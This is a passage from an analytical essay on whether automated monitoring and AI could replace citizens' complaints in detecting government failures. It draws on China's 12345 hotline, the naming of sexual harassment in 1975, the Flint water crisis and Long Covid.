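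This could work well for problems that recur, such as roofs that leak every July. But if the city repaired the roofs before anyone phoned, the models would have fewer recent complaints to learn from. The city would then need inspections or surveys to find out whether fewer people were phoning because their roofs were sound or because they had given up.

### Falling petitions and rising calls

Some people may already have given up complaining. Besides the hotlines, China has an older system of petitions, which people submit in person, by letter or online. Online filing has made petitioning much easier, and in most provinces more than half of petitions now arrive electronically. Yet in *Martin Dimitrov on 'Dictatorship and Information'*, Dimitrov told Marquis that the number of petitions is falling. He interprets this, like the decline in Bulgaria, as a sign of lost trust, and says that protests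 have become more common.

The growing number of calls in Beijing doesn't necessarily contradict him, because people use the hotline and the petition system for different things. Most callers have a question or a dispute with a company, while a petitioner is more likely to have a grievance against a government office. Some workers who would once have petitioned over unpaid wages may also now phone 12345 instead, which would explain part of the fall in petitions. Zhang told Zheng that calls were growing more slowly or falling in many cities because people could do more of their business online. To find out whether trust was declining, a government would have to follow the same kind of grievance across all the channels.

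The evidence on protest is also incomplete. Dimitrov and a former student, Zhu Zhang, analysed 65,000 protests from 2013 to 2016 and found that police attended most of them and that officials rarely negotiated. The series stops in 2016 because the authorities detained the person collecting the reports, so it can't show whether protest has increased since then.

### Growth figures and night lights

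Citizens may also improve official information without sending a complaint to Beijing. Until 2020, Chinese local governments calculated their own gross domestic product (GDP), and their leaders' careers depended partly on the result. *Social Media Can Suppress or Fuel Misinformation at Its Source* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) compared the official figures of 292 cities from 2011 to 2019 with estimates based on the brightness of each city's lights at night in satellite images. On average, the cities overstated growth by 2.3 percentage points.

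The researchers then looked at what happened when a city government began to publish economic news on the messaging app WeChat, where many more people would see its claims. The effect depended on civic engagement, which they measured by how many lawsuits residents brought against the government and how many comments they left on its message boards. In one of their main estimates:

change in overstatement = −0.47 − 0.82 × engagement

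Joining WeChat was associated with a fall of about 1.3 percentage points in the overstatement in cities where engagement was one standard deviation above average, and a rise of about 0.35 points where it was one standard deviation below. Wang and colleagues suggest that false claims are risky where residents are likely to challenge them, while elsewhere a WeChat account is just another place to make them.

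Posts with specific economic data were also associated with less exaggeration, and promotional posts without data with more. Sulphur dioxide figures, which cities also falsify but don't have to publish on social media, showed no comparable pattern. This makes it less likely that the explanation is that honest governments were keener on WeChat. However, the average effect of joining WeChat is statistically weak, and night lights are only a rough guide to a city's economy.

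The satellites detected the exaggeration without residents' help, and the central government could run the same check. Passive sensing is good at finding false figures in this case, but residents who speak up may discourage officials from inventing them.

### November 2022

The end of China's zero-Covid policy was the clearest recent test of what protest adds to monitoring. The government had relied on lockdowns, mass testing and quarantine for nearly three years. On 24 November 2022 a fire killed ten people in Urumqi, a city under lengthy restrictions, and many Chinese believed that Covid barriers had trapped the victims. Within days people were protesting in several cities, many holding blank sheets of paper. On 7 December the government announced the broadest easing of controls since the pandemic began.

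Dimitrov told Marquis that the government already knew zero-Covid was unpopular before the protests. That is very plausible, because China has a secret police, a ruling party with members almost everywhere, and journalists who write classified reports on public discontent for the leadership. Hotline calls about locked gates and missing food would also have revealed discontent. But no archive for 2022 is open, so nobody outside the government can check what its leaders read or believed.

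He also thinks the protests gave the government a pretext to end the policy. If so, the government made little use of that pretext. Anastasopoulos and Lian note that officials told the public the virus had weakened. The authorities blamed the protests on hostile foreign forces.

Three other developments could explain the easing without any protest. One was that the Omicron variant was spreading faster than officials could trace it. Reported infections reached a record of about 40,000 a day in late November, which officials could see directly from test results. But rising infections didn't always lead to easing, since Shanghai had responded to an Omicron outbreak that spring with a two-month lockdown.

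The economy was another reason zero-Covid ended. Lockdowns closed shops and factories, and local governments had to pay for repeated testing. The leadership could have learned from ordinary statistics that this was unsustainable. But the costs had been building up for months, so they better explain why the policy had to end than why it ended that week.

The government had also begun to loosen the rules before anyone marched. On 11 November it issued 20 measures, one of which shortened quarantine for travellers and for people who had been in contact with a case, which is good evidence that change was coming. But it announced a new campaign to vaccinate the elderly only on 29 November, and officials following a careful plan would surely have vaccinated them before letting the virus spread in winter. The haste suggests that something forced them to act sooner than they had planned. It could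 have been the protests, but an outbreak they could no longer contain would have had the same effect.

The protests probably hastened a decision that infections and costs had already made hard to avoid. These pressures came within the same few weeks, so no comparison can separate their effects.

The leaders could learn from the protests that people in several cities at once were willing to stand in the street under cameras and risk arrest, and that some were making political demands as well as asking for the lockdowns to end. A measure of opinion could not have shown them this, even if it had already shown them how many people hated the lockdowns. Officials who had monitored the anger for months would still have had to guess whether it would lead to a revolt, as with Lohmann's ten potential rebels.

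The blank sheets also show a limit of automated reading. They contained no words for a classifier to score, yet people who saw them knew what they meant. Software could learn to recognise a blank sheet after the first night, but by then the police would have noticed too. The authorities later detained some of the participants. Surveillance is well suited to finding them because they had already appeared in public.

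### Other reasons for listening

China's leaders may keep a complaint hotline alongside mass surveillance because they have concluded that surveillance isn't enough, but they could have other reasons. In *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, Chen, Pan and Xu (2016) sent requests for help with welfare benefits to 2,103 Chinese county governments through their websites. About a third responded. Counties were more likely to respond when the message threatened collective action or a report to higher authorities. These threats added no information about the benefit problem, so officials were reacting at least partly to pressure.

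A complaint is also safer for the government than a protest. In CACR's *Martin K. Dimitrov on China's Regime Resilience in Comparative Perspective* (2023), Dimitrov pointed out that a complaint passes privately between a citizen and an office, which can settle it before others hear about it, while a protest invites others to join. Fifty tenants who each phone 12345 about the same landlord may never learn of one another. The city sees all fifty calls and can act on the pattern without facing a crowd outside the housing office. Complaints also help city leaders discipline their subordinates, and they give angry people somewhere to turn.

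All of these would be reasons to keep the hotline even if cameras and software could supply every fact that callers provide, so having both systems doesn't prove that monitoring falls short. The way the hotline works is better evidence, because Beijing uses callers to find out what the problem is, which office should deal with it and whether that office has done so. If a city closed its hotline and relied on monitoring alone, that would be a real test, but Chinese cities are spending money to make theirs easier to use.

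## Can passive data detect an injustice that has no name yet?

A complaint to a Chinese hotline can circulate for a long time if it fits no office's duties. Carmita Wood's 1975 claim for unemployment benefits in New York State had a similar problem. Wood had resigned as an administrative assistant to a Cornell University professor. The stress of fending off his sexual advances had made her physically ill, according to Baker's *How Did Diverse Activists in the Second Wave of the Women's Movement* (2005). *Time* adds that Cornell had refused her request for a transfer. The state denied her claim.

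Wood took her story to Lin Farley, who taught a Cornell course on women and work. The previous autumn, Farley had asked the women in her class to talk about their jobs, and found that every one had quit or been fired at least once because of men's behaviour. Now the staff and students realised that Wood's experience matched their own. According to Farley's colleague Karen Sauvigné, none of them had ever told anyone.

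They founded a group called Working Women United and planned a public meeting. While preparing the publicity, they coined the term "sexual harassment". Their press release of 3 April, *Working Women Join to Fight Sexual Exploitation* (Farley, Meyer and Sauvigné, 1975), contains one of the earliest printed uses of the term. It also refers to "sexual exploitation" and "sexual intimidation", so they had not yet settled on one name. On 4 May, 275 women came to the meeting, and about 20 testified.

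Philosophers usually follow the account of Wood's claim in the journalist Susan Brownmiller's 1999 memoir. In that version, when an official asked why she had left her job, Wood could not find words for what had happened, so she gave "personal reasons". The press release instead reports a ruling that sexual harassment, and the illness it caused, were not good cause for leaving a job, and that Wood's reasons were "personal" and "non-compelling". Both versions could be true if Wood wrote "personal reasons" on the form and explained herself later. But if officials had heard her explanation and dismissed it, more data about her would not have helped.

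### What the records would have shown

At the May meeting, Susan Meyer, one of the organisers, told the audience that there was "no data at all" on how often this happened. She handed out a questionnaire, and Silverman's *Sexual Harassment* (1976) reports answers from 100 women who had attended and 50 food-service workers. (Nemy's *Women Begin to Speak Out Against Sexual Harassment at Work*, a New York Times article from August 1975, gives the number as 185.) Seventy per cent had been harassed at work. Most of the sample had chosen to attend a meeting on the subject, so the figure can't represent working women in general. Silverman's figures on how women responded to the latest incident are more useful here, because they suggest how much an employer's records would have contained.

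| Response | Share | Likely trace in the employer's records |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored it or pretended not to notice | 36% | None |
| Complained to the man himself | 25% | None |
| Other, mostly remarks to the man or to colleagues | 16% | None |
| Complained through official channels | 12% | A complaint |
| Quit | 9% | A resignation |
| Asked for a transfer | 2% | A transfer request |

About three-quarters of the incidents would have left no trace, and half of the remainder would have left one only because a woman complained.

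Some records would have misled an analyst. Working Women United's *Speak-Out on Sexual Harassment of Women at Work* (1975), a transcript of the meeting, includes the testimony of Lou Edelman, who had worked in a company mail room. Her boss kept touching her after she told him to stop. One day she lost her temper and refused an order. She then did the work, but he put a letter in her file calling her disobedient. When she told the personnel office about the touching, an official warned her that she could be sued for slander and offered to remove the letter if she left within four months. An analyst with every company file would have seen a difficult employee who resigned.

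Silverman, who taught at Ithaca College, described something similar. While they were working together, a male colleague told her about a sexual experience with his wife, and months later he told Silverman's husband about a dream in which she walked round his bed. When she came up for tenure, he wrote in her permanent file that she was "bitter", "immature" and "vicious". In both cases, the data came from the man whose behaviour was the problem. Software trained on such files could learn to rate women who object to their bosses as poor workers.

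Health records might have shown that something was wrong. In the survey, 78 per cent of harassed women reported emotional or physical effects, and some mentioned migraines or stomach aches. But jobs can make people ill in many ways. One witness, a restaurant cashier, lost a promised promotion after refusing to go out with a manager. She also worked ten-hour shifts at the till without being allowed to sit down.

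Sentiment analysis would have found plenty of anger, which 78 per cent of the harassed women reported, along with fear, guilt and, for 10 per cent, feeling flattered. It might have revealed little about the cause. Louisa, an 18-year-old whom drunken students had jeered at in a delicatessen, recalled telling herself only that the job made her "uptight" before she quit. Software that searched for the new phrase "sexual harassment" would also have counted jokes as reports, because men at a local factory who had seen the leaflet for the meeting spent the day shouting "That's sexual harassment!" and laughing.

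The best passive method would probably have been to compare how many men and women left each supervisor. If one professor had lost six secretaries in three years while his neighbours had lost one each, the university would have known which office to ask about without any woman having to accuse anyone first. But the secretaries might have left because he shouted or made them work late, so somebody would still have had to ask them why.

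### Whether the women already knew

The philosopher Miranda Fricker uses Wood's case in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) to explain what she calls hermeneutical (interpretive) injustice. It occurs when people cannot make sense of an important part of their experience, or cannot explain it to others, because their group has had too little influence on the concepts their society shares. In the early 1970s, men held most of the positions in law, journalism and universities, where such concepts take shape. There were words for flirting and for not being able to take a joke, but none for the harm Wood had suffered.

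Fricker notes that the harasser lacked the concept too, but this didn't harm him and may even have suited him. She also distinguishes Wood from a patient whose disease doctors don't yet understand. A similar gap in knowledge harms the patient, but that gap is bad luck, because it didn't result from anyone's lack of power.

If Fricker is right, relying on complaints has a serious weakness, because people can't report a wrong they have no way to describe. This gives some support to using passive data, which at least don't require the victim to describe it.

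Miranda Fricker's critics think she underestimates what victims of unnamed injustices understood. In *Two Kinds of Unknowing* (2011), Rebecca Mason objects that a concept missing from the dominant group's vocabulary may be familiar to the people who need it. Gaile Pohlhaus (2012) uses the term "willful hermeneutical ignorance" for powerful people's refusal to learn concepts that others have already worked out.

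The early lawsuits support the critics. Baker recounts that between 1974 and 1976, six federal district courts in the United States issued opinions in cases brought by women who had suffered sexual advances at work. The first, in Paulette Barnes's case, came in August 1974, about eight months before the press release. Three of the six women were Black, and two of those worked for federal agencies that dealt with race discrimination. They knew that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned race and sex discrimination at work, and saw that precedents on racial harassment might apply to what had happened to them. They had identified the wrong and the law it broke without the new term. Five of the six courts ruled against the women, treating the matter as personal.

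The testimony from Ithaca supports both sides, sometimes within one person's story. Kate Harps, a secretary at Cornell, had stopped dating her boss, who then began finding fault with everything she did. She complained to his superior, the university's ombudsman and a dean. When a friend raised her case with the director of personnel, he asked only whether her boss was touching her. Her boss wasn't, and the director had no interest in any other kind of harassment. Harps had plainly understood that something was wrong, but she told the meeting that she had believed the problem was her own inability to cope, and that hearing other women was changing her mind.

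Harps added that each time she talked about it, she remembered incidents she had buried. Wood's daughter, Angela Faust, had listened to other women at an earlier meeting and come to recognise her own business partner's treatment of her. The organisers asked the audience not to challenge anyone, so some of these memories may be inaccurate. Still, the women learned something from these conversations that they had not been able to put into words before, so it could hardly have appeared in their earlier messages or diaries.

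### Wants and claims

The political theorist Hanna Pitkin explained in *Justice* (1981) that someone who takes a private grievance into public debate has to turn "I want", which reports a fact about herself, into "I am entitled to", which appeals to a standard that applies to other people too. They can accept the standard, reject it, or argue that it doesn't cover her case.

In the press release, Wood made an argument instead of describing how she felt. She said that a woman's position at work should depend "solely on her ability to perform the job", and that leering, pinching and propositions were as intolerable as "poor lighting, safety hazards or insufficient ventilation". Employers already accepted responsibility for bad ventilation, so anyone who rejected her claim had to explain why this conduct was different. The employers in the early lawsuits tried to do so by calling it bad manners.

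A mood score does not give anyone a standard to argue about. Janet Oestreich, a waitress, told the meeting about a customer who began rubbing her back at the coffee urn. When she told him to stop, he cursed her and threatened to spill coffee on her, and she ended up in tears. Both were upset, but he was louder, so software that scored their distress might well have rated his higher. To decide that she had a grievance and he didn't, an official would need the principle that customers have no right to touch a waitress.

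People can also claim things to which they have no right, so a ruler shouldn't believe every claim. But he can learn from a claim what to examine, and the examination may change the claim. The boundaries of sexual harassment changed in this way, and none of them could have been found in the data. Working Women United first defined it as treating women workers as sexual objects, which included refusing to hire women whom an employer found unattractive. *Sexual harassment*, from the University of Edinburgh's Gender Equalities at 50, quotes Farley's 1978 book, which defined it as unsolicited male behaviour that asserts "a woman's sex role over her function as a worker". Women in mining and construction then argued that the term should cover abuse from fellow workers as well as a boss's demands. Wisconsin's law of 1978 covered only the most severe forms, Michigan's of 1980 was much broader, and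 in 1986 the Supreme Court accepted that a hostile working environment could break the law.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson examined a larger change of this kind, Britain's abolition of slavery, in her lecture *Social Movements, Experiments in Living, and Moral Progress* (2014). She argues that power biases people's moral judgement in their own favour, and that the powerful rarely correct this bias by reasoning among themselves. They usually have to face what she calls contention, in which others press claims against them through petitions, boycotts, lawsuits and, in the Caribbean, revolts by the enslaved. Contention makes it harder to ignore people whose claims had never counted.

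British merchants had kept extensive records of slavery for generations, and a massacre on the slave ship *Zong* shows how little people could learn from such records alone. In 1781 the crew threw about 130 captive Africans into the sea. The case reached an English court because the ship's owners claimed insurance for the victims as lost cargo. The dispute was less about what had happened than about whether to treat it as a loss of cargo or as murder. Olaudah Equiano, a formerly enslaved man, brought the case to the campaigner Granville Sharp, who tried and failed to have the crew prosecuted for murder. In 1792 some 390,000 people signed petitions against the slave trade, but Parliament did not abolish it until 1807.

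Records helped once people were arguing against the slave trade. The abolitionist Thomas Clarkson searched the crew lists of slave ships to show how many sailors died on them. A government with better data might have calculated death rates sooner, but it would still have needed a reason to treat captives' deaths as more than a commercial loss. Abolitionists spent decades supplying that reason.

### Labels and clusters

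The insurers' category and the unemployment office's "personal reasons" have a close counterpart in software. A classifier works from a label set, the fixed list of categories into which it can sort what it reads. For each text it usually calculates a probability for every label, and these add up to 1:

p(pay) + p(hours) + p(health) + p(personal) = 1

The classifier then assigns the label with the highest probability. If sexual harassment isn't on the list of labels, the classifier never calculates a probability for it, and the probabilities of the listed labels still add up to 100%.

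Suppose a state has 10,000 resignation letters, and 300 of the writers left because of harassment. Clerks filed 200 of those 300 letters under "personal", 70 under "health" and 30 under "hours". If software were trained on the clerks' labels and reproduced every one, it would score 100 per cent for accuracy but identify no cases of harassment, even with a million more letters labelled the same way.

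Adding the label "other" helps a little, because an official could then read the letters that fit no other label. A program can also flag letters for which no label has a high probability. But a letter that says "I have been ill and can't face the office" fits "health" well enough that neither method would pick it out.

Clustering doesn't need a label set. The software converts each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar content have similar numbers, and then groups those that lie close together. One common method, k-means, chooses the groups to make this total as small as possible:

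sum, over all texts, of (distance from the text to the centre of its group)²

The method can reveal a group of letters that nobody expected, such as 40 from secretaries who mention working late and feeling ill. But the formula treats letters from people who have suffered a wrong the same way as letters from people who like gardening.

Clustering might also have missed what the women in Ithaca had in common. Oestreich talked about tips and coffee, Edelman about mailboxes, and Silverman about tenure. A program that grouped their stories by vocabulary would quite likely have put the waitress with other waitresses and the professor with other professors. Farley told the meeting that the issue united the secretary to Cornell's president with the woman serving hash at a local diner, who might otherwise think they had nothing in common. An analyst could have the program group the stories by the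 relationship between the people in them, but only after suspecting that the relationship mattered.

### Could a language model propose the concept?

Language models greatly strengthen the case for passive data, because they can compare stories by what happens in them. A model that read the testimony of a waitress, a mail-room clerk and a professor could probably detect that each describes a man with power over her job making sexual demands. The women recognised the pattern from a few dozen stories, so the task doesn't seem to require unusual insight.

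Researchers have built tools that do something like this. *Concept Induction* (2024), by Michelle Lam and colleagues, describes LLooM, which uses a language model to summarise samples of text, suggest concepts that connect them, and check every text against each concept. In a collection of political posts that researchers already knew well, LLooM suggested a concept they had overlooked: attacks on the other party's positions.

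*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, by Rajiv Movva, Kenny Peng and colleagues (2025), looks for patterns that predict an outcome. For resignation letters or exit interviews, their method would work roughly like this:

1. A program breaks the numerical version of each text down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active in any one text.
2. It selects the features that best predict an outcome, such as whether the woman's replacement also left within a year.
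3. A language model reads texts in which a selected feature is strong and others in which it is absent, and describes the difference in words.
4. The researchers test that description on texts the program has not used.

This method produced about twice as many statistically significant findings as earlier methods on real text collections, including speeches in the US Congress and newspaper headlines. It could plausibly replace the label "personal reasons" with "describes avoiding being alone with a supervisor". That would be a real discovery, made without anyone having listed the category beforehand.

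But the choice of outcome limits what the method can find. If the outcome were resignation, most of Silverman's respondents would count as having stayed, and the pattern might look weak. LLooM doesn't need an outcome, but it may produce dozens of concepts, only one or two of which describe a wrong.

A language model could plausibly also help with that step by comparing the pattern with existing law and arguing, as the Black plaintiffs did in the 1970s, that if racial harassment counts as discrimination, this should too. Testing today's models would tell us little about whether a model could have produced that argument in 1974, because they have learned the term "sexual harassment" from millions of texts. A fair test would use a model trained only on earlier writing, which would also have taught it that such behaviour was a joke or a private matter.

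Even a good proposal would need checking with the people it describes. They might object, as Susan Madar did in Ithaca, that it left out women whom employers rejected for their looks. They might also say that the model had mistaken a friendship for an abuse of power. Some women in Ithaca denied that there was a general problem, and Silverman heard one say that any woman "who has it together" could handle it. A model can list these objections, but counting them can't settle whether they are right.

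The greatest difficulty is getting the texts. Edelman's experience with the personnel office suggests that people may tell an employer very little in exit interviews. Diaries and messages to friends might contain more, but the cashier told nobody for two years about an earlier boss who had attacked her when she was 16. Connie Korbel, who worked in Cornell's personnel department, said there were things she had never told anyone and probably never would.

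Whether such a system would replace voice depends on which texts it reads. If it reads complaints, resignation letters or exit interviews, it is reading articulated voice, and may find a pattern across a thousand letters that no single writer could see. If it reads diaries and private messages, it is overhearing people, as the SD did on the trams. This would spare them the risk of complaining, but they would still need to have put the experience into words, if only for themselves.

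People may also stop writing candidly once they know that an official is using software to monitor what they write. The organisers in Ithaca took this problem seriously. Wood (1975) wrote in *Woman Alone* that coming forward had filled her with fear and self-doubt, even with two witnesses to support her. Farley and colleagues barred the press from the meeting so that women could speak as freely as possible. Sauvigné promised that the organisers would turn off the tape recorder for any woman at the open microphone who asked.

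## Who notices a problem that nobody measures?

Unlike Carmita Wood, who had trouble naming what had happened to her at Cornell, people in Flint, Michigan, could say what was wrong in 2014. Their tap water was discoloured and smelled foul, and they thought it was giving them rashes. For more than a year, officials said the water was safe, and by their own measurements it met the legal standard for lead.

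### How the tests missed the lead

Flint had bought treated water from Detroit for more than 45 years. On 25 April 2014, under a state-appointed emergency manager who was cutting the city's costs, it switched to water from the Flint River. The river water was more corrosive, and the city's plant did not add the phosphate that helps stop pipes from releasing lead. In a March 2016 court brief, groups suing the city and the state said residents soon complained about the water and reported rashes, hair loss and vomiting.

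Flint's residents could not see or smell lead, but corroding pipes also release iron, which discolours water. In *Evaluating Water Lead Levels During the Flint Water Crisis*, Pieper, Martin and colleagues found that homes with more iron in their water tended to have more lead (a correlation of 0.40). People who complained about the colour were therefore reporting an unreliable sign of the same corrosion.

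The federal Lead and Copper Rule sets out how a city should test:

1. It chooses homes at high risk. At least half must have lead service lines, the pipes that connect a house to the main, unless the city has too few of them.
2. Residents fill a bottle with the first water from a tap that nobody has used for several hours.
3. If more than 10 per cent of the samples contain over 15 micrograms of lead per litre, the city has to act. The figure to watch is therefore the 90th percentile, the level that nine samples in ten do not exceed.

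Flint reported a 90th percentile lead level of 6 parts per billion in 2014 and 11 in 2015. Both results passed, but the city had sampled the wrong homes. Pieper and colleagues checked the addresses against a database of pipes and found only nine homes with lead service lines in the 2014 sample and seven in the 2015 sample. The city had also told residents to run their taps for several minutes the night before sampling, which can wash out some of the lead. Miguel Del Toral, a manager at the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), called this "pre-flushing" a way to exploit a loophole, according to the ACLU of Michigan.

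Pieper and colleagues drew groups of 30 homes from samples that residents had collected in August 2015, and varied how many homes in each group had lead pipes. They found that the choice of homes alone could decide the result.

| Share of homes with lead pipes | Average 90th percentile (micrograms per litre) |
|---|---|
| None | 18.2 |
| Half, as the rule requires | 31.2 |
| All | 68.4 |

Homes with copper service lines only gave 10.7, almost the same as the city's official 11.

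### Testing again

LeeAnne Walters was one of the people who complained. In March 2015 the city tested her tap and found 397 micrograms of lead per litre, more than 26 times the limit, even after pre-flushing, according to Flint Water Study's *Timeline of Events* (2015). Her report prompted further sampling and a memo from Del Toral to his superiors, *High Lead Levels in Flint, Michigan* (2015), which warned that the whole city might be at risk. On 4 August she phoned Marc Edwards, an engineer at Virginia Tech, as Edwards recounts in *Resignations Are Justified*.

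Later that month Walters and other residents handed out 300 sampling kits and got 277 back. The 268 valid samples had a 90th percentile lead level of 26.8 micrograms per litre, and 17 per cent were over the limit. Volunteers with discoloured water may have been keener to take part, which would push the result up, but only 12 per cent of the homes had lead pipes, which would push it down. Walters also helped publish the results, so the separate evidence from children's blood is useful.

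Mona Hanna-Attisha, a Flint paediatrician, had access to the blood tests that her hospital, Hurley Children's, had processed. *Elevated Blood Lead Levels in Children Associated With the Flint Drinking Water* (Hanna-Attisha, LaChance and colleagues, 2016) reports that the share of Flint children under five with elevated lead rose from 2.4 per cent in 2013 to 4.9 per cent in 2015. The hospital's slides give 736 children before the city switched from Detroit's water and 737 after, so the number with elevated lead rose from about 18 to about 36. The numbers are small, but the rise was largest in the neighbourhoods with the most lead in their water (6.6 points), and there was no significant change outside the city. Hanna-Attisha announced the findings on 24 September 2015, and Flint went back to Detroit's water on 16 October.

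*Blood Lead Levels Among Children Aged <6 Years* (Kennedy, Yard and colleagues, 2016), a larger analysis by the federal Centers for Disease Control, found elevated lead in 3.1 per cent of tests in the year before the switch and 5.0 per cent in the eight months after it.

Michigan's health department had these blood tests all along. In July 2015 one of its researchers, Cristin Larder, found that the results for July, August and September 2014 were above the range that random variation would explain. According to FactCheck.org's *False Claims About Flint Water*, she wrote that this "doesn't say anything about causality, but it does warrant further investigation". Her department attributed the rise to the season and disputed Hanna-Attisha's findings until 1 October.

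In Flint, the governor also heard citizens' complaints, but he believed the measurements instead. Davis, Kolb and colleagues (2016), in their *Final Report* for the task force he appointed, found that his office kept trusting two state departments despite months of complaints.

### An illness without a column

Flint's officials did measure lead, whereas official Covid dashboards in the spring of 2020 didn't count people who stayed ill. The dashboards counted cases, hospital admissions and deaths. Someone who caught the virus in March, recovered poorly at home and still couldn't climb the stairs in July was counted only as a March case, and only if she had managed to get a test.

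In February a joint report by the World Health Organization and China put the typical recovery from a mild case of Covid-19 at about two weeks. Patients who were still ill in their seventh week began to find one another online. Callard and Perego (2021), in *How and why patients made Long Covid*, trace what followed. Both had the illness, and Elisa Perego coined its name, so they have a stake in who gets the credit, but most of their dates come from public posts, articles and broadcasts. The April date comes from McCorkell, Assaf and colleagues (2021), in *Patient-Led Research Collaborative*.

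| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2020 | Patients describe lasting symptoms on social media |
| 13 April | A patient's article in the New York Times brings thousands of people to a support group |
| 11 May | A team made up entirely of patients publishes the first survey, listing over 50 symptoms |
| 20 May | Perego first uses #LongCovid |
| 19 June | The WHO's technical lead, who in May had seen very little evidence of persistent illness, mentions "lingering effects" |
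| 9 July | A study finds that 87.4 per cent of a group of hospital patients still had a symptom 60 days after falling ill |
| 21 August | The head of the WHO meets patients |

The July study covered only people who had been in hospital, and most of the patients writing online had not been. Anthony Fauci, then the most prominent US adviser on the pandemic, cited patients' chat groups when he acknowledged the illness that same day.

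Britain's Office for National Statistics published the first official estimates of long COVID in December 2020, about nine months after patients began to describe the illness. *Characterizing long COVID in an international cohort*, another patient-led survey, noted in July 2021 that there was still no agreed definition, and the WHO settled on one that October. By March 2023 about 1.9 million people in the United Kingdom were reporting symptoms, according to *Accessing care for Long Covid from the perspectives of patients*, and even that figure comes from asking people how they feel.

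The patients themselves could not have produced a reliable estimate of how many people stayed ill. Their first survey put the chance of full recovery by day 50 below 20 per cent, but people who had recovered in a week had little reason to answer a survey about prolonged symptoms. A better early estimate came from a public symptom-tracking app, which suggested in June that one person in ten was still ill after three weeks. Patients had been putting the app's figures into hashtags since May because they knew they lacked a reliable figure of their own.

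### Aims choose the data

*The Long or the Post of It?* gives several reasons why official recognition took so long, including that officials put the acute emergency ahead of chronic illness and that too little research followed what happened to infected people across the whole population. The focus on the emergency probably led to the lack of research. A government that is afraid of running out of hospital beds counts admissions, judges its policies by them, and spends money on counting them faster.

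Suppose two policies each lead to 10,000 admissions and 1,000 deaths, but the first leaves 20,000 people ill for months and the second leaves 80,000. An AI that scores policies by admissions and deaths will rate them equally. Counting admissions and deaths more accurately wouldn't reveal the difference, and nothing in the data would indicate that long illnesses had been left out.

Flint's blood tests had a milder form of the same problem. American doctors test young children for lead mainly because of old paint, which toddlers swallow as dust, so most tests are on children aged one or older. Lead in water especially endangers babies who drink formula made with tap water, but only 145 of the 1,694 tests in the first months after the switch were on babies under one. Kennedy and colleagues warn that the harm to them may be underestimated. Cambri, Goldsworthy and colleagues (2024), in *Flint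 Tooth Fairy (Flint Assessment of In-Utero and At-Risk Young)*, call routine blood screening a poor indicator of lead from water, partly because lead doesn't stay in the blood for long. They plan to test children's milk teeth for lead instead.

Still, tests designed for paint did detect the problem with the water. Data collected for one purpose can reveal a failure elsewhere. This is the main hope for a governing AI that collects nearly everything and looks for anything unusual.

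### Could software have noticed?

In Flint it probably could have. A common way to detect an anomaly is to set a limit above the usual level:

limit = usual share + 3 × √(usual share × (1 − usual share) ÷ number of tests)

According to Kennedy and colleagues, 3.2 per cent of tests were elevated in the summer before the switch. There were 653 tests in the summer after it, which puts the limit at about 5.3 per cent, and 6.0 per cent of them were elevated. (This limit treats the 3.2 per cent as exact, although it comes from only 588 tests.) Comparing one summer with another also weakens the excuse that the rise was seasonal. A program that ran this check automatically could have raised the alarm in the autumn of 2014, about a year before Virginia Tech did, and it would have identified lead as the problem, which the complaints about colour and smell did not.

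A governing AI would run this check on so many things that it would get many false alarms. If it followed a million series of figures, about 1,350 would cross the limit each month by chance alone. More would cross it for real but harmless reasons, such as a new clinic testing more children in an older part of town. A stricter limit would cut the false alarms, but Flint's figure was only about four standard errors above normal, so a limit of five standard errors would have missed it. Complaints would help the AI choose which alarms to look into first. A rise in blood lead deserves more attention in a city where people have been objecting to the water for months.

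Long Covid would have been much harder to detect this way because the pandemic had already disrupted people's usual behavior in the spring of 2020. A phone that never left the house might have belonged to somebody who was ill or obeying a lockdown. Patients were also seeing doctors less often in person. A language model used to analyze Twitter posts in April would surely have found the patients, but only because they had written about their illness.

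The same software would also have flagged emptier roads and quieter airports, since an anomaly is just something unusual. To pick out exhausted people as the anomaly that mattered, it would have needed an aim that covered them, such as "keep people healthy." An AI with an aim that broad might have thought to ask about recovery without hearing from anybody, since doctors already knew that some viral infections leave people tired for months. Chemists likewise had reason to worry about untreated river water in old pipes, because Washington, D.C., had a lead crisis after changing its water treatment in the early 2000s. But in both cases the experts took up the question late, after people who were ill or had foul water brought it to them.

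### When records come first, and when complaint is wrong

Flint's water caused a second problem that official records did show early. Genesee County, which includes Flint, normally had 6 to 13 cases a year of Legionnaires' disease, a pneumonia caught by inhaling bacteria from water. In 2014 it had 42, and county health officials asked the state's environmental department to help investigate, according to emails described by the World Socialist Web Site (2016). Each patient knew only that he had pneumonia, so only someone who could see all the cases together could detect the outbreak. The task force found that health officials were slow to tell the public about it.

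Testing sewage can give an even earlier warning. In 2022 British health officials found poliovirus in London's sewage, although no doctor had reported a case of paralysis. Most people who catch polio never feel ill, so there was nobody to complain. But laboratories were already looking for poliovirus, just as doctors already had a name and a test for Legionnaires' disease.

People who complain about a problem can also blame the wrong cause. From the late 1990s, many parents wrongly blamed the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine for their children's autism. They had often seen signs of autism appear after the vaccination, because children get the vaccine soon after their first birthday, around the age when those signs tend to become noticeable. But a parent cannot see how the same child would have developed without the vaccine. Danish researchers compared more than 650,000 children and reported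 in 2019 that those who'd had the vaccine were no more likely to be autistic than those who hadn't.

The cause of the rise in special education enrolment in Flint's schools after the crisis is less settled. Lead is an obvious possible cause, but *Did a Nocebo Effect Contribute to the Rise in Special Education Enrollment* asks whether the expectation of harm was partly responsible. It points out that the share of young children with elevated blood lead fell from 5.42 per cent in 2011 to 1.85 per cent in 2019, despite a rise in the summer of 2014. The decline makes lead less likely to explain the whole increase, but doesn't rule it out, because the blood tests largely missed the babies who may have drunk the most water.

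### Raising a suspicion and testing it

People who live with a problem can raise suspicions about it because they notice things that no official has thought to record. But they are badly placed to establish the cause, since that usually requires a comparison with people who weren't exposed. Measurement can provide that comparison, so it makes sense for a ruler to use complaints to help decide what to measure, and then check the complaints against the results.

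Flint's officials could have claimed to be doing this. They had heard the complaints, and their tests had apparently ruled out a lead problem, much as the Danish study ruled out the vaccine. But the Danish study could have detected a harm if there had been one, because it included both vaccinated and unvaccinated children. Flint's sample included hardly any lead pipes, so the tests were unlikely to detect lead. An AI could check for this kind of flaw before dismissing a complaint if it had honest records of how officials took the samples. In Flint, the people who looked for the flaw were largely those who disbelieved the result, so complainants may be needed at the testing stage as well.

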